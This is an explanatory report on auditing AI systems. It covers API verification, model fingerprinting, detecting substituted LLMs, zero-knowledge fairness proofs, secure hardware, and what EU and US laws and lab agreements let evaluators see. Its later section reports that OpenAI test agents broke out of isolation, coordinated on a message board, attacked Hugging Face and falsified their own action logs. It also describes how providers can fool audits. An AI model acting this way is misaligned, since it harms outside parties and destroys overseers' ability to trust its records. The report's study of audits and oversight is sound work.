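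Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor who can verify every API answer from scraped data doesn't need the API, because the scraped data would support the same estimate. An auditor who does need the API therefore has to trust it. Verification can still be useful, because the theorem leaves out the extra work of scraping. In their main example, a regulator wants to know whether a video platform pays creators in line with their popularity. One API query returns a creator's total views and earnings. Getting the same totals from the website requires visiting every video the creator has published. The regulator can do that for a few creators and use the API for the rest.

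An audit can reach the right verdict even with an inaccurate proxy. In another simulation, the API used each person's recorded sex to predict high incomes, while the public service showed only first names. Guesses of sex based on those names were right 69 per cent of the time. The ratio between the two sexes' rates of favourable predictions was 0.25 with the true data and 0.36 with the guesses. Both are well below the 0.8 that a common rule of thumb requires, so the auditor still reached the right verdict.

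The remaining problem is how to divide a budget of t queries. The auditor spends a share β on the API alone. The rest pays for checks, each of which costs one API query and k page visits, where k is the average number of videos per creator. This gives

checks = t(1 − β)/(k + 1)

API answers = tβ + checks

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.25/API answers)

The researchers simulated 1,000 creators, a third of whom earned ten times as much per view as the others. The platform hid this by understating the earnings of a fifth of the privileged group. They report that about 200 queries, with β = 0.46, give a margin of error of 10 percentage points and a 96 per cent chance of catching the platform.

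The margin of error follows from the formula, but the 96 per cent doesn't. The 200 queries were 0.25 per cent of all possible queries, which implies about 79 videos per creator. If checking a creator meant querying all their videos, the 108 queries left for checks would cover only one or two creators. Only one creator in 15 had false earnings, so the chance of catching the platform would be about 10 per cent. A check that needs fewer queries could explain the 96 per cent. In the simulation, every video shows how much its creator earns per view, so one video is enough to contradict the API. At two queries per check, the auditor could check 54 creators and would catch the platform about 98 per cent of the time. It is more efficient to look for a detail that can expose a false answer in a few queries than to reconstruct the whole answer.

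All this depends on scraped data that the platform hasn't manipulated. Platforms limit bots and try to detect them, and a platform that recognises a regulator's scraper can also feed it misleading data. Meta's clean-up of scam ads in Japan would also have passed the test, because Meta removed the same ads from the library and from its platforms. A bank has no public page to scrape, so the nearest equivalents are testers who pose as applicants and real customers who share the decisions they received.

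### Repeating questions after the audit

An auditor can also compare a system's current answers with its past ones. Godinot looked for a way to do this that takes few resources by examining model fingerprints, which are tests that use a model's answers to tell whether it is a copy of another model. Developers mostly use these tests to detect stolen copies of their models.

His simple baseline asks again about inputs that the original model got wrong. Good models tend to agree on correct answers, but each makes its own mistakes. (He calls the method the Anna Karenina Heuristic, after the novel's opening line about unhappy families.) If the model is unchanged and always answers the same input in the same way, its answers will all match. If the provider has replaced it, one query reveals this with a probability of at least

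(d − e′)/e

where d is the share of inputs on which the two models disagree, e is the old model's error rate and e′ is the new model's. The proof is short. Wherever the old model was right and the new one disagrees, the new one must be wrong, which happens on at most a share e′ of inputs. The other disagreements all fall on the old model's mistakes.

Suppose the bank's old model misjudges 10 per cent of applicants, the new one misjudges 8 per cent, and they disagree on 12 per cent. A query about one of the old model's mistakes has at least a 40 per cent chance of exposing the change, while a random query has a 12 per cent chance. With ten queries, the chance rises to at least 99 per cent using old mistakes and 72 per cent using random queries.

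In tests on image classifiers, the baseline did about as well as much more complex fingerprints. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (2024), the paper version of this work, describes every fingerprint as a choice of queries, a way of summarising the answers and a decision rule.

Fingerprints designed to catch stolen models can miss changes that an auditor needs to detect. A thief may fine-tune a stolen model or quantize it (store its weights with less precision to save memory), and a good fingerprint should still recognise the copy. The benchmarks therefore count such copies as the same model. With 100 queries, the baseline recognised all the quantized and fine-tuned copies as the original. For a regulator, each of those would be a missed change, and fine-tuning could easily make a fair model unfair. If the system isn't random, the regulator could instead treat any different answer as a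 change.

The baseline also requires the old model's answers. A developer checking whether its model was stolen owns the original and can get these answers privately, but a regulator with only query access had to ask the bank for them, so the bank knows which answers to preserve.

### Changes in language models

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a different answer doesn't prove that the model has changed. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found a way to use this randomness to detect changes. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model should always produce the most likely token (a word or part of a word). But for some prompts two tokens are tied for most likely, and the answer switches between them even at zero. A tiny change to the model's weights breaks the tie, and one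 of the answers disappears.

Their method sends short random prompts three times each and keeps the ones that get different answers. It records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference. Later, it sends each prompt three more times and compares the frequencies of the answers with those in the reference. If two answers are equally likely, three samples will all match a quarter of the time even if the model hasn't changed, so the method averages the results over the five prompts.

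On a benchmark of small open-weights models, this black-box method reached an AUROC of 0.9, and 0.87 when detecting a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost $2.20 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best rival black-box method would cost $67 a year and reached an AUROC of 0.88. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that can also detect a single step of fine-tuning. It uses the probabilities the model assigns to one token, which only some APIs reveal.

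Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a particular model) for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to one with 14 billion.

The method doesn't work on every endpoint, as the researchers found suitable prompts for only 78 per cent of the 131 they surveyed. The method also reacts to any kind of change, including new server software, so an alarm is a reason to repeat the audit but isn't evidence that the system has become unfair.

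### Comparing with a genuine copy

Someone who pays for a named language model can compare the answers they get with those of a copy they trust, such as the developer's own API or a downloaded version. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) tests how well this works when a provider substitutes a cheaper model.

Small changes to a model were hard to detect from its text. In earlier work, classifiers trained to recognise a model's style could tell different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy. Cai and colleagues found that the same approach did no better than chance at telling a model from its quantized version. A statistical test comparing the distributions of the two models' answers could detect quantization in some larger models, but it also did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized version. A provider could also recognise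 questions from well-known benchmarks and send only those to the genuine model.

A customer also could not check the model by turning off the randomness and looking for identical answers. Across 100 prompts, commercial services never exactly reproduced the output of the researchers' own copies of two models. Token probabilities gave a stronger signal, but they also varied with hardware and software, and a provider can stop revealing them.

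Later tests are better at detecting small or partial substitutions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) applied its test to quantized and fine-tuned models as well as complete replacements. *KBF* (2026) uses questions near the limit of the genuine model's knowledge. In simulations, it caught 95 per cent of providers that sent as few as 15 per cent of requests to a cheaper model.

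Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask the endpoint for random digits, because models are bad at randomness in characteristic ways. They first learn how often the genuine model and a suspected substitute give an answer that looks odd for the genuine one. The substitute's share of the requests is then about

(odd answers observed − odd answers from the genuine model) / (odd answers from the substitute − odd answers from the genuine model)

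If the genuine model gives odd answers 1 per cent of the time, the substitute 61 per cent and the audited endpoint 19 per cent, then the provider is sending about 30 per cent of requests to the substitute. For pairs of models that differed enough, the method detected a substitution of that size 85 per cent of the time and raised a false alarm in 1.7 per cent of cases with no substitution.

Users don't always get the model they were promised, at least from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints from three such services, 11 failed a fingerprint test and three more deviated substantially. The model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 37 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 84 per cent through Google's own API. The researchers caution that a fingerprint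 is evidence of which model is running, but not proof. A service that passes the test could also switch models later.

### What these tests miss

The more sensitive a test is, the more often it reacts to harmless differences. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared pairs of providers that offered the same model, their test flagged 14 of 15 pairs as different. They attribute this to quantization and differences in low-level software. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) warns that a provider's own system prompt can change a model's writing so much that a text-based test wrongly flags an honest provider for substitution. It instead tests which tools a model chooses to use, such as a search engine or a calculator, because that choice depends less on the system prompt.

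A provider may also work to defeat the test. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) distinguishes between providers that ignore the possibility of an audit, providers that recognise known test questions and send them to the genuine model, and providers that train the cheap model to imitate the genuine one. Its test is aimed at the first two kinds, and draws fresh everyday questions for every audit to make recognition harder. Imitation is also a practical threat, since other researchers have fine-tuned a weaker model to defeat fingerprinting.

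All these tests also fail if the provider serves different models to different customers. If the bank uses the audited model for anyone who might be an auditor, every comparison from the auditor's account will match. A disguised account helps, but only until the bank recognizes it. The bank's loan model also has no public copy, so the auditor can compare new answers only with the bank's earlier ones.

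### Proving a fact about a secret model

The bank could instead prove that its committed model has some property without revealing the model. Suppose the bank approves everyone whose income is at least 60, a cutoff it keeps secret (incomes are in thousands). The auditor will choose two applicants from each group, and the bank wants to prove that it approves the same number from each.

1. The bank joins its cutoff to a long random number, puts them through a hash function (which turns any input into a short, fixed-length value) and publishes the result. This is the commitment. The bank can't switch to another cutoff later, because finding a second input with the same hash is infeasible. The random number keeps the cutoff secret. Without it, the auditor could hash every plausible cutoff and see which one matched.

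2. The auditor names the applicants. The two in group A have incomes of 90 and 50, and the two in group B have incomes of 70 and 30.

3. The bank writes its decisions as equations. Let d be 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, so d(1 − d) = 0. To show that a decision follows from the cutoff, the bank calculates

   y = d × (income − cutoff) + (1 − d) × (cutoff − 1 − income)

   and shows that y isn't negative by writing it as a sum of eight binary digits. For the income of 70, d is 1 and y is 10. Another equation states that the approvals in the two groups are equal, and others tie the cutoff to the commitment.

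4. The bank commits to all the numbers in these equations. The auditor then picks a random number r from an enormous range, and the bank has to prove that

   E₁ + rE₂ + r²E₃ + … = 0

   where each E is the error in one equation. If every equation holds, the sum is zero for any r. If even one fails, the sum is a polynomial that is zero for only a few values of r, and the bank has practically no chance that the auditor picks one of them.

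5. Cryptographic techniques let the auditor check the sum while the numbers in it remain secret. The auditor learns that the statement is true and nothing else, which makes this a zero-knowledge proof.

Now suppose the bank had committed to a cutoff of 80. It would approve only the applicant with an income of 90. To make the groups look equal, it would have to give a false decision for at least one applicant. If it claimed to approve the income of 70, y would be −10, and if it claimed to refuse the income of 90, y would be −11. No sum of binary digits can equal a negative number. (The arithmetic wraps around at a huge prime number, so −10 becomes a number far too large for eight digits.)

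Even a true statement reveals something about the cutoff. The auditor can infer from equal approvals for these four applicants that the cutoff isn't between 31 and 50 or between 71 and 90. An auditor who could request many such proofs could eventually work out the cutoff, so the parties have to agree on which questions the bank will answer.

The proof's security depends on assumptions about what computers can't do. For a 256-bit hash function, the known general method of finding two inputs with the same hash takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A faster algorithm for general logic problems wouldn't necessarily threaten this, even if it took less than exponential time, because a single use of the common hash function SHA-256, written as a logic problem, has tens of thousands of variables. The speed-up would have to be enormous to beat 2¹²⁸ attempts. Faster methods of factoring large numbers wouldn't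 affect hash functions either, because they don't rely on factoring.

The oblivious audit's private retrieval relies on a different problem, Learning With Errors. An attack on another scheme with similar mathematics would be a reason to re-examine the retrieval scheme, but wouldn't necessarily break it. Some proof systems use elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. The bank would need such an attack before the audit ends to cheat on it, but someone who breaks the secrecy of an old proof years later might still learn about the model.

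### Four proof systems

Researchers have built several systems that apply such proofs to fairness. Shamsabadi and colleagues created Confidential-PROFITT (2023), Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ZkAudit (2024), and Franzese and colleagues OATH (2025). FairProof (2024) comes from a group that includes Yadav and Chaudhuri, who also worked on auditing with explanations. The four prove quite different things:

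| System | What the provider proves | Models | What needs a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-PROFITT | It trained the model with a procedure that enforces fairness on the committed data | Decision trees | The training |
| FairProof | People similar to this customer would get the same decision | Small neural networks | Each decision |
| ZkAudit | The committed data produced the committed weights, and an agreed calculation on either gives the stated result | Image classifiers and simple recommendation systems | The training and each audit question |
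| OATH | The model treated groups similarly across the requests it received in use | Classifiers that produce scores, with up to tens of millions of parameters | A sample of the answered requests |

The amount of computation depends largely on what needs a proof. ZkAudit needs the most because it covers every step of training, but it also lets an auditor check the training data, such as whether it included a particular copyrighted work. FairProof gives each customer evidence about their own decision, but the provider has to compute a new proof every time. OATH can handle much larger networks because it reduces the computation by checking only a sample.

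OATH is the closest fit for an audit of the bank's parity gap because it measures fairness on the applications customers sent. Confidential-PROFITT's guarantee covers the training data, which may not resemble later applications. FairProof covers individual fairness, meaning equal treatment of similar people, which a bank can satisfy while approving far fewer people from group B.

Godinot and colleagues point out that cryptographic systems usually need the provider's active cooperation and can require a lot of extra computation. None of the four covers a large language model. A model with tens of millions of parameters is less than a hundredth the size of an 8-billion-parameter language model, which is small by current standards. Cai and colleagues describe the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for large language models as substantial and see more immediate promise in hardware.

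### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. Through a procedure called attestation, the chip can also prove to outsiders which program is running:

1. When the enclave starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software and, if the system is set up for it, of the model's weights.
2. The chip signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
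3. A user's computer checks the signature and compares the hash with a published one.
4. The user's computer encrypts the request with the enclave's public key. The matching private key never leaves the enclave, so no other program can read the request.

An auditor could test the model inside an enclave and publish the model's hash. Customers' software could then refuse to use any service that reports a different hash. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, this method doesn't require expressing the model's computation as equations, so it also works for large models.

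The cost is modest. Cai and colleagues ran a language model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 chip, with and without the secure mode:

| | Without | With | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, one request | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 | 3% |
| Wait for the first token, one request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Wait for the first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |

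Commercial providers normally handle many requests at once, so the 3 per cent loss is probably the most relevant figure for their costs. However, the test covered one small model on a single chip, and the largest models need many chips working together.

Some prototypes also run part of the auditor's work in an enclave. The auditor and the provider agree on a question and on the exact program that will answer it, such as an open-weights language model with a fixed prompt. The program reads the provider's private records inside the enclave and releases only the answer, so the auditor never sees the records. The provider can't alter the check. However, attestation doesn't show that the provider supplied all of its records.

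Users of secure hardware have to trust the manufacturer to protect its keys and to build chips without serious flaws. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by observing side effects such as timing or memory use. Someone also has to read the software behind the hash, because an enclave would run even a program that recognises auditors and gives them special answers. Cai and colleagues therefore want the software around the model to be open source, and they want a reliable way to check the hashes of the weights. They still regard attestation as the most robust defence against substitution, and they think the main obstacle is persuading providers to adopt it.

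### What a commitment takes out of the argument

The case against one-off audits of flexible models assumes that the provider can change its model afterwards. A commitment to the model removes that assumption only if later decisions come with evidence that the committed model produced them.

In the pool of 1,000 applicants, an audit of 50 people from each group found a gap of 0.3, but the bank could still switch to a model with any gap from −0.87 to 0.93. If the bank had committed to its model first, the only uncertainty would come from sampling. By the Hoeffding bound, the committed model's gap would lie between 0.03 and 0.57 with 95 per cent confidence, and a larger sample would narrow the range. The auditor wouldn't have to know the hypothesis class.

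The bank must commit to its model before the auditor draws the audit set, and it must not be able to predict who will be in it. If the bank knew the set before committing, it could train a flexible model to give fair answers for those 100 people and whatever answers it likes for everyone else. It could then commit to that model, prove every answer correct and use it for all its customers without breaking any rule. The bank must also commit to the model itself, not just to a table of answers as in the oblivious audit.

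Neither a commitment nor a proof about the model makes the test data representative. The bank with a cutoff of 60 could correctly prove that it approves equal numbers from both groups among the four chosen applicants. Yet in the population from the earlier cutoff example, it approves 75 per cent of group A and 25 per cent of group B, a gap of 0.5. The auditor has to draw the test applicants from a trustworthy source, or the bank has to prove its gap on the applications it actually received, as with OATH, and show that it left none out.

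A commitment also doesn't show that every application goes to the committed model. The bank could send some applications to a second model, or apply a rule that rejects them before they reach the model. To rule this out, the bank has to provide a proof or an attestation with each decision that covers the whole path from application to decision, and customers have to check it.

Random checks by a small share of customers will probably catch substitution on a large scale. Suppose each customer's software has a 1 per cent chance of verifying the evidence, and the bank can't tell who will check. If the bank sends 500 customers to another model, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. If it sends only ten, the chance is about 10 per cent. A customer worried about being one of a few exceptions would therefore need to check their own decision.

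## What laws and audit agreements let auditors see

Most of what an auditor of the loan system could use, such as customer records or a proof about the model, has to come from the bank. The bank may provide this material because a law requires it or because the bank has agreed to an audit. European Union law gives public authorities wide powers to demand access. The best-known laws in New York City and California give outside auditors no such powers. The companies that build the largest AI models have begun to let evaluators work inside their offices, on terms they negotiate with each evaluator.

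### The bank under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems that judge people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so it would cover the loan system. Article 74 gives the market surveillance authority, which for a bank is normally the financial supervisor, full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data, as far as its tasks require. Article 21 adds the system's automatically generated logs. Together, these articles give the authority strong outside-the-box access.

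Source code is harder to get. The authority has to make a reasoned request, and two conditions must hold:

- It needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements.
- It has exhausted the tests and checks it can do with the provider's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

Annex VII lets only notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk systems before they go on sale, see the trained model and its parameters. They can do so once all other reasonable means have failed. Credit-scoring systems don't go through a notified body, because the Act lets their providers certify them. Article 74 doesn't mention the weights, so a supervisor who wanted the bank's weights would have to rely on its general power to demand technical data about a product.

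Letting the supervisor see code only as a last resort protects trade secrets and does little harm if the bank is honest. But the early checks use material the bank supplies. If the bank has picked its records as carefully as the biased sample with a gap of 0.1 was picked, the supervisor will find nothing wrong and never get grounds to ask for more.

An older EU regulation on product safety checks, which the AI Act extends to AI systems, offers a way around this. It allows unannounced inspections and lets officials acquire products under a cover identity without having to try other means first. An official who applied for a loan under a false name would get the answer a customer gets, which is what faithfulness requires. The regulation was written for physical products, though, so it is unclear how far it would cover invented loan applicants.

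Under Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, start with the documentation and can ask the supervisor to organise a test of the system only if the documentation isn't enough. For a parity gap, testing should come first, because a few thousand queries would measure the gap better than any document.

The Act therefore supports an accurate estimate well, since the logs record real decisions about real applicants. Faithfulness depends on whether the supervisor uses its inspection powers. Persistence depends mostly on trusting the bank, because although a substantial modification requires a new assessment, the bank does that assessment itself and is the first to judge whether a change is substantial. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring.

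### General-purpose models

Different articles cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Article 91 lets the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, request documents and information from the provider. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, without having to show that such requests were insufficient.

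For an evaluation, the Commission can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, the power to fine began in August 2026.

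Article 92 is worded broadly enough that the Commission could argue for access to weights, which would let it fine-tune the model or read its internal activity. But the request must state its purpose, reasons and deadline, so the provider knows that an evaluation is coming and where the queries will arrive. Nothing in the article requires the provider to give evidence that the model behind the API used for the evaluation is the one customers use. The Commission would have to check this itself, for instance by comparing the answers with those from ordinary paid accounts.

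The Act also largely exempts research and development on models before they reach the market. A company may use such a model internally for months, and it is doubtful that Article 92 applies during that time.

### Large platforms

The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It gives different people different access:

| Who | What they can see | What becomes public |
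|---|---|---|
| The Commission | Premises, records, databases and algorithms, with explanations from the company | Its decisions, without confidential information |
| An auditing firm, every year | All relevant data and premises | The audit report, from which the platform can remove confidential information |
| Vetted researchers | Data needed to study systemic risks in the EU | Their results, which they must publish free of charge |

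The Commission can inspect a platform without trying less intrusive measures first. It can also order a platform to preserve documents, which matters when the evidence is in internal memos. An inspection could find the internal documents that described Meta's clean-up of scam ads, which no number of searches in its Ad Library would have exposed.

The Act entitles the annual auditor to wide access, but the platform chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. The Act limits the resulting conflict of interest by barring firms that have recently sold the platform other services and by forbidding fees that depend on the result.

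Researchers apply through a national regulator. The platform then has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that disclosure would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to provide the data or suggest suitable alternative data. A separate rule gives researchers easier access to public data. Platforms comply with it partly through research APIs, which can be incomplete, as TikTok's was.

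Of these laws, this one supports faithfulness most strongly, because outsiders can compare what a platform supplies with what its users see. The yearly audits and the power to monitor a platform also partly support persistence. None of this applies to the bank, because it isn't an online platform.

### New York City and California

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit of automated hiring tools but gives the auditor no right to see anything. The employer or the tool's vendor hires an independent auditor and supplies the data, normally from past use of the tool. For each group, the auditor divides the share of candidates the tool selects by the share in the group with the highest rate. If the bank's approval rates of 70 and 40 per cent were hiring rates, this impact ratio would be 0.4/0.7, or 0.57. The employer publishes a summary and may keep using the tool whatever the result,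 because the law sets no minimum ratio.

An auditor can do all this with a spreadsheet, without querying the tool. The result is accurate if the records are complete and there are enough of them. The law leaves it to whoever prepared the spreadsheet to make sure the data is faithful. Under the law, an audit can also remain valid for a year, even if the vendor retrains the model the following week.

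California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the largest AI models. The biggest of these developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report that describes the role of outside evaluators. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

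The law doesn't let an auditor see the model, the training data or the code. It does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers, so developers face some legal deterrent against lying. But an outside auditor who relies on these documents still has to trust the company on accuracy, faithfulness and persistence.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Goyal and colleagues explain that it covers death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The most prominent AI incident of 2026, an attack on the company Hugging Face, did not trigger this duty.

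### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and some 700 joined the attack.

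OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate, two from the non-profit evaluator METR and one from the research group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they could see. They spent six days on the premises, spread over three visits, and had:

- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, including their chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works)
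- 1.2 million entries from the message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers
- about $400,000 worth of free use of another OpenAI model to analyse all this

On the access grid, the investigators had logs but no access to the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't test whether the model would do the same thing again. They also couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, though OpenAI supplied more data when they asked.

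How OpenAI chose the transcripts matters as much as how many it provided. For the first two visits, it provided about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection could easily distort the picture of what the other agents were doing. On the third visit, the team received 1,196 transcripts, many of them new, from a simple search for any agent that had used the board.

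The team then checked for gaps by drawing 100 messages from the board at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. A sample of that size can measure the missing share to within about ten percentage points at worst. The investigators concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. This check is weakened because the messages and the transcripts both came from OpenAI.

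The logs had another problem, which OpenAI had not caused: some agents had learned to falsify the record of their own actions. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found clear evidence of such tampering in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases they saw were small experiments, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to notice. Research on manipulated audits considers the risk that a provider will alter evidence. With capable agents, the audited system may alter it too, even if the provider is honest.

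The three people also had too much material to read themselves, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. So they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they describe as significantly worse than human researchers'.

The investigation was limited to seven agreed questions about which models took part, what they did and why. OpenAI set the dates, and the scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and how well the safeguards had worked. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed the team to quote only thirty snippets from the chains of thought, so the team paraphrased others. Wijk and colleagues state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

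They also write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in the future, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

Goyal and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call this the sole external investigation of the breach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that the company also engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But a firm that advises the company is in a different position from investigators who publish their own report.

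### Evaluators with desks inside the company

After the breach, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. METR had already tried a more limited arrangement. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought.

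Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Ten days later, Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The table compares the three arrangements whose terms are clearest.

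| | Can see | Restrictions | Can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, without a veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models and earlier versions from training, training data, test results and monitoring systems | OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
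| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A few models, at least one of them unreleased, with raw chains of thought, alignment tests and many transcripts | OpenAI approves the team and decides on requests for more access | Its own report, with redactions, but no results about models used only internally |

Of the other two assessors at OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) run so far. Goodfire, which studies models' internal activity, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. This work is closer to a service than to an audit, although Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns.

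Anthropic's agreement with METR gives access much closer to an employee's. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR has promised to describe the scope and limits of its access in its report. Other evaluators at Anthropic get less access. The company plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish.

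OpenAI gives assessors less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

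Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Transluce plans to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. These disclosures reveal no company secrets and let readers see where an evaluator had to stop, but they don't show what the evaluator would have found.

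The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident attributes it mainly to a research prototype that was never meant for release. If Transluce found a dangerous fault in a model like that, it couldn't publish the result, though it could tell OpenAI and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings.

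Redactions can also weaken a report that the company cannot veto. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers could see METR's conclusion but could not check much of the evidence for it.

For the evaluators, working inside the company helps most with faithfulness. Someone who can read training records, run the models and question the engineers is much harder to mislead than someone with only API access, because a false answer has to fit everything else they see. The company can still show them a version that isn't in use, so it would help to compare that version with the public service. The guarantee of persistence ends when the evaluators leave, after six weeks or four months, and OpenAI's users will once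 more have to trust that nothing important has changed.

The public has to trust the evaluators as well. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and the investigators of the Hugging Face breach took none either, apart from the free computing. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but evaluators still depend on the companies for future invitations.

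### Why companies limit access

The main objection to giving auditors more access is that it could expose trade secrets. Details of a model's architecture or training could save a competitor months of work, and evaluators may work for several companies. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds its architecture for this reason, although it generally tries to share it after internal approval when the stakes justify it. But evaluators may need the same information to judge a risk. A person with experience of past dealings between labs and evaluators told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions.

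Another concern is personal data, since the loan system's logs contain people's incomes and debts, and a chatbot's logs can contain almost anything. Companies also fear that someone could steal the weights and get a working copy of a model that may have been very expensive to train.

Withholding the internals doesn't remove all these dangers. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people with ordinary API access worked out characteristics of a model, extracted some of its training data or used its answers to train a copycat model. Any paying customer can attempt this, so the extra risk from an evaluator, who is known to the company and bound by contract, should be compared with the risk the company already accepts from millions of strangers.

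On-site review protects fairly well against theft of the weights, because it can give evaluators de facto white-box access on the company's own computers. A program running in secure hardware could analyze personal data and release only the result.

Leaks through people's memories are harder to prevent. Anthropic tries to prevent them by separating the six METR staff from their METR colleagues, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. According to Reuters, the labs and evaluators also discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Having lab employees watch would undermine the evaluation, since staff are unlikely to speak freely about safety problems in front of an observer from their own company. METR has asked for private interviews with staff. Barring evaluators from working at two labs at once would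 be less harmful, but there are few qualified evaluators, and the rule would make it harder for them to compare companies.

Tiered access lets a company start with an evaluator it doesn't know well and widen access as trust grows. That is reasonable for the company, but it makes access depend on how much the company trusts the evaluator, when the public wants the audit to show how far it can trust the company. It would be better to base the level of access on what the audit is trying to find out, since searching for hidden behaviour requires access to many more of a model's internals than measuring a parity gap does.

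Staged requests keep disclosure to a minimum because the auditor asks for more only when simpler evidence is not enough. They work best when the auditor decides whether the evidence is enough. OpenAI itself decides on further access, while under the AI Act the authority decides and must give reasons.

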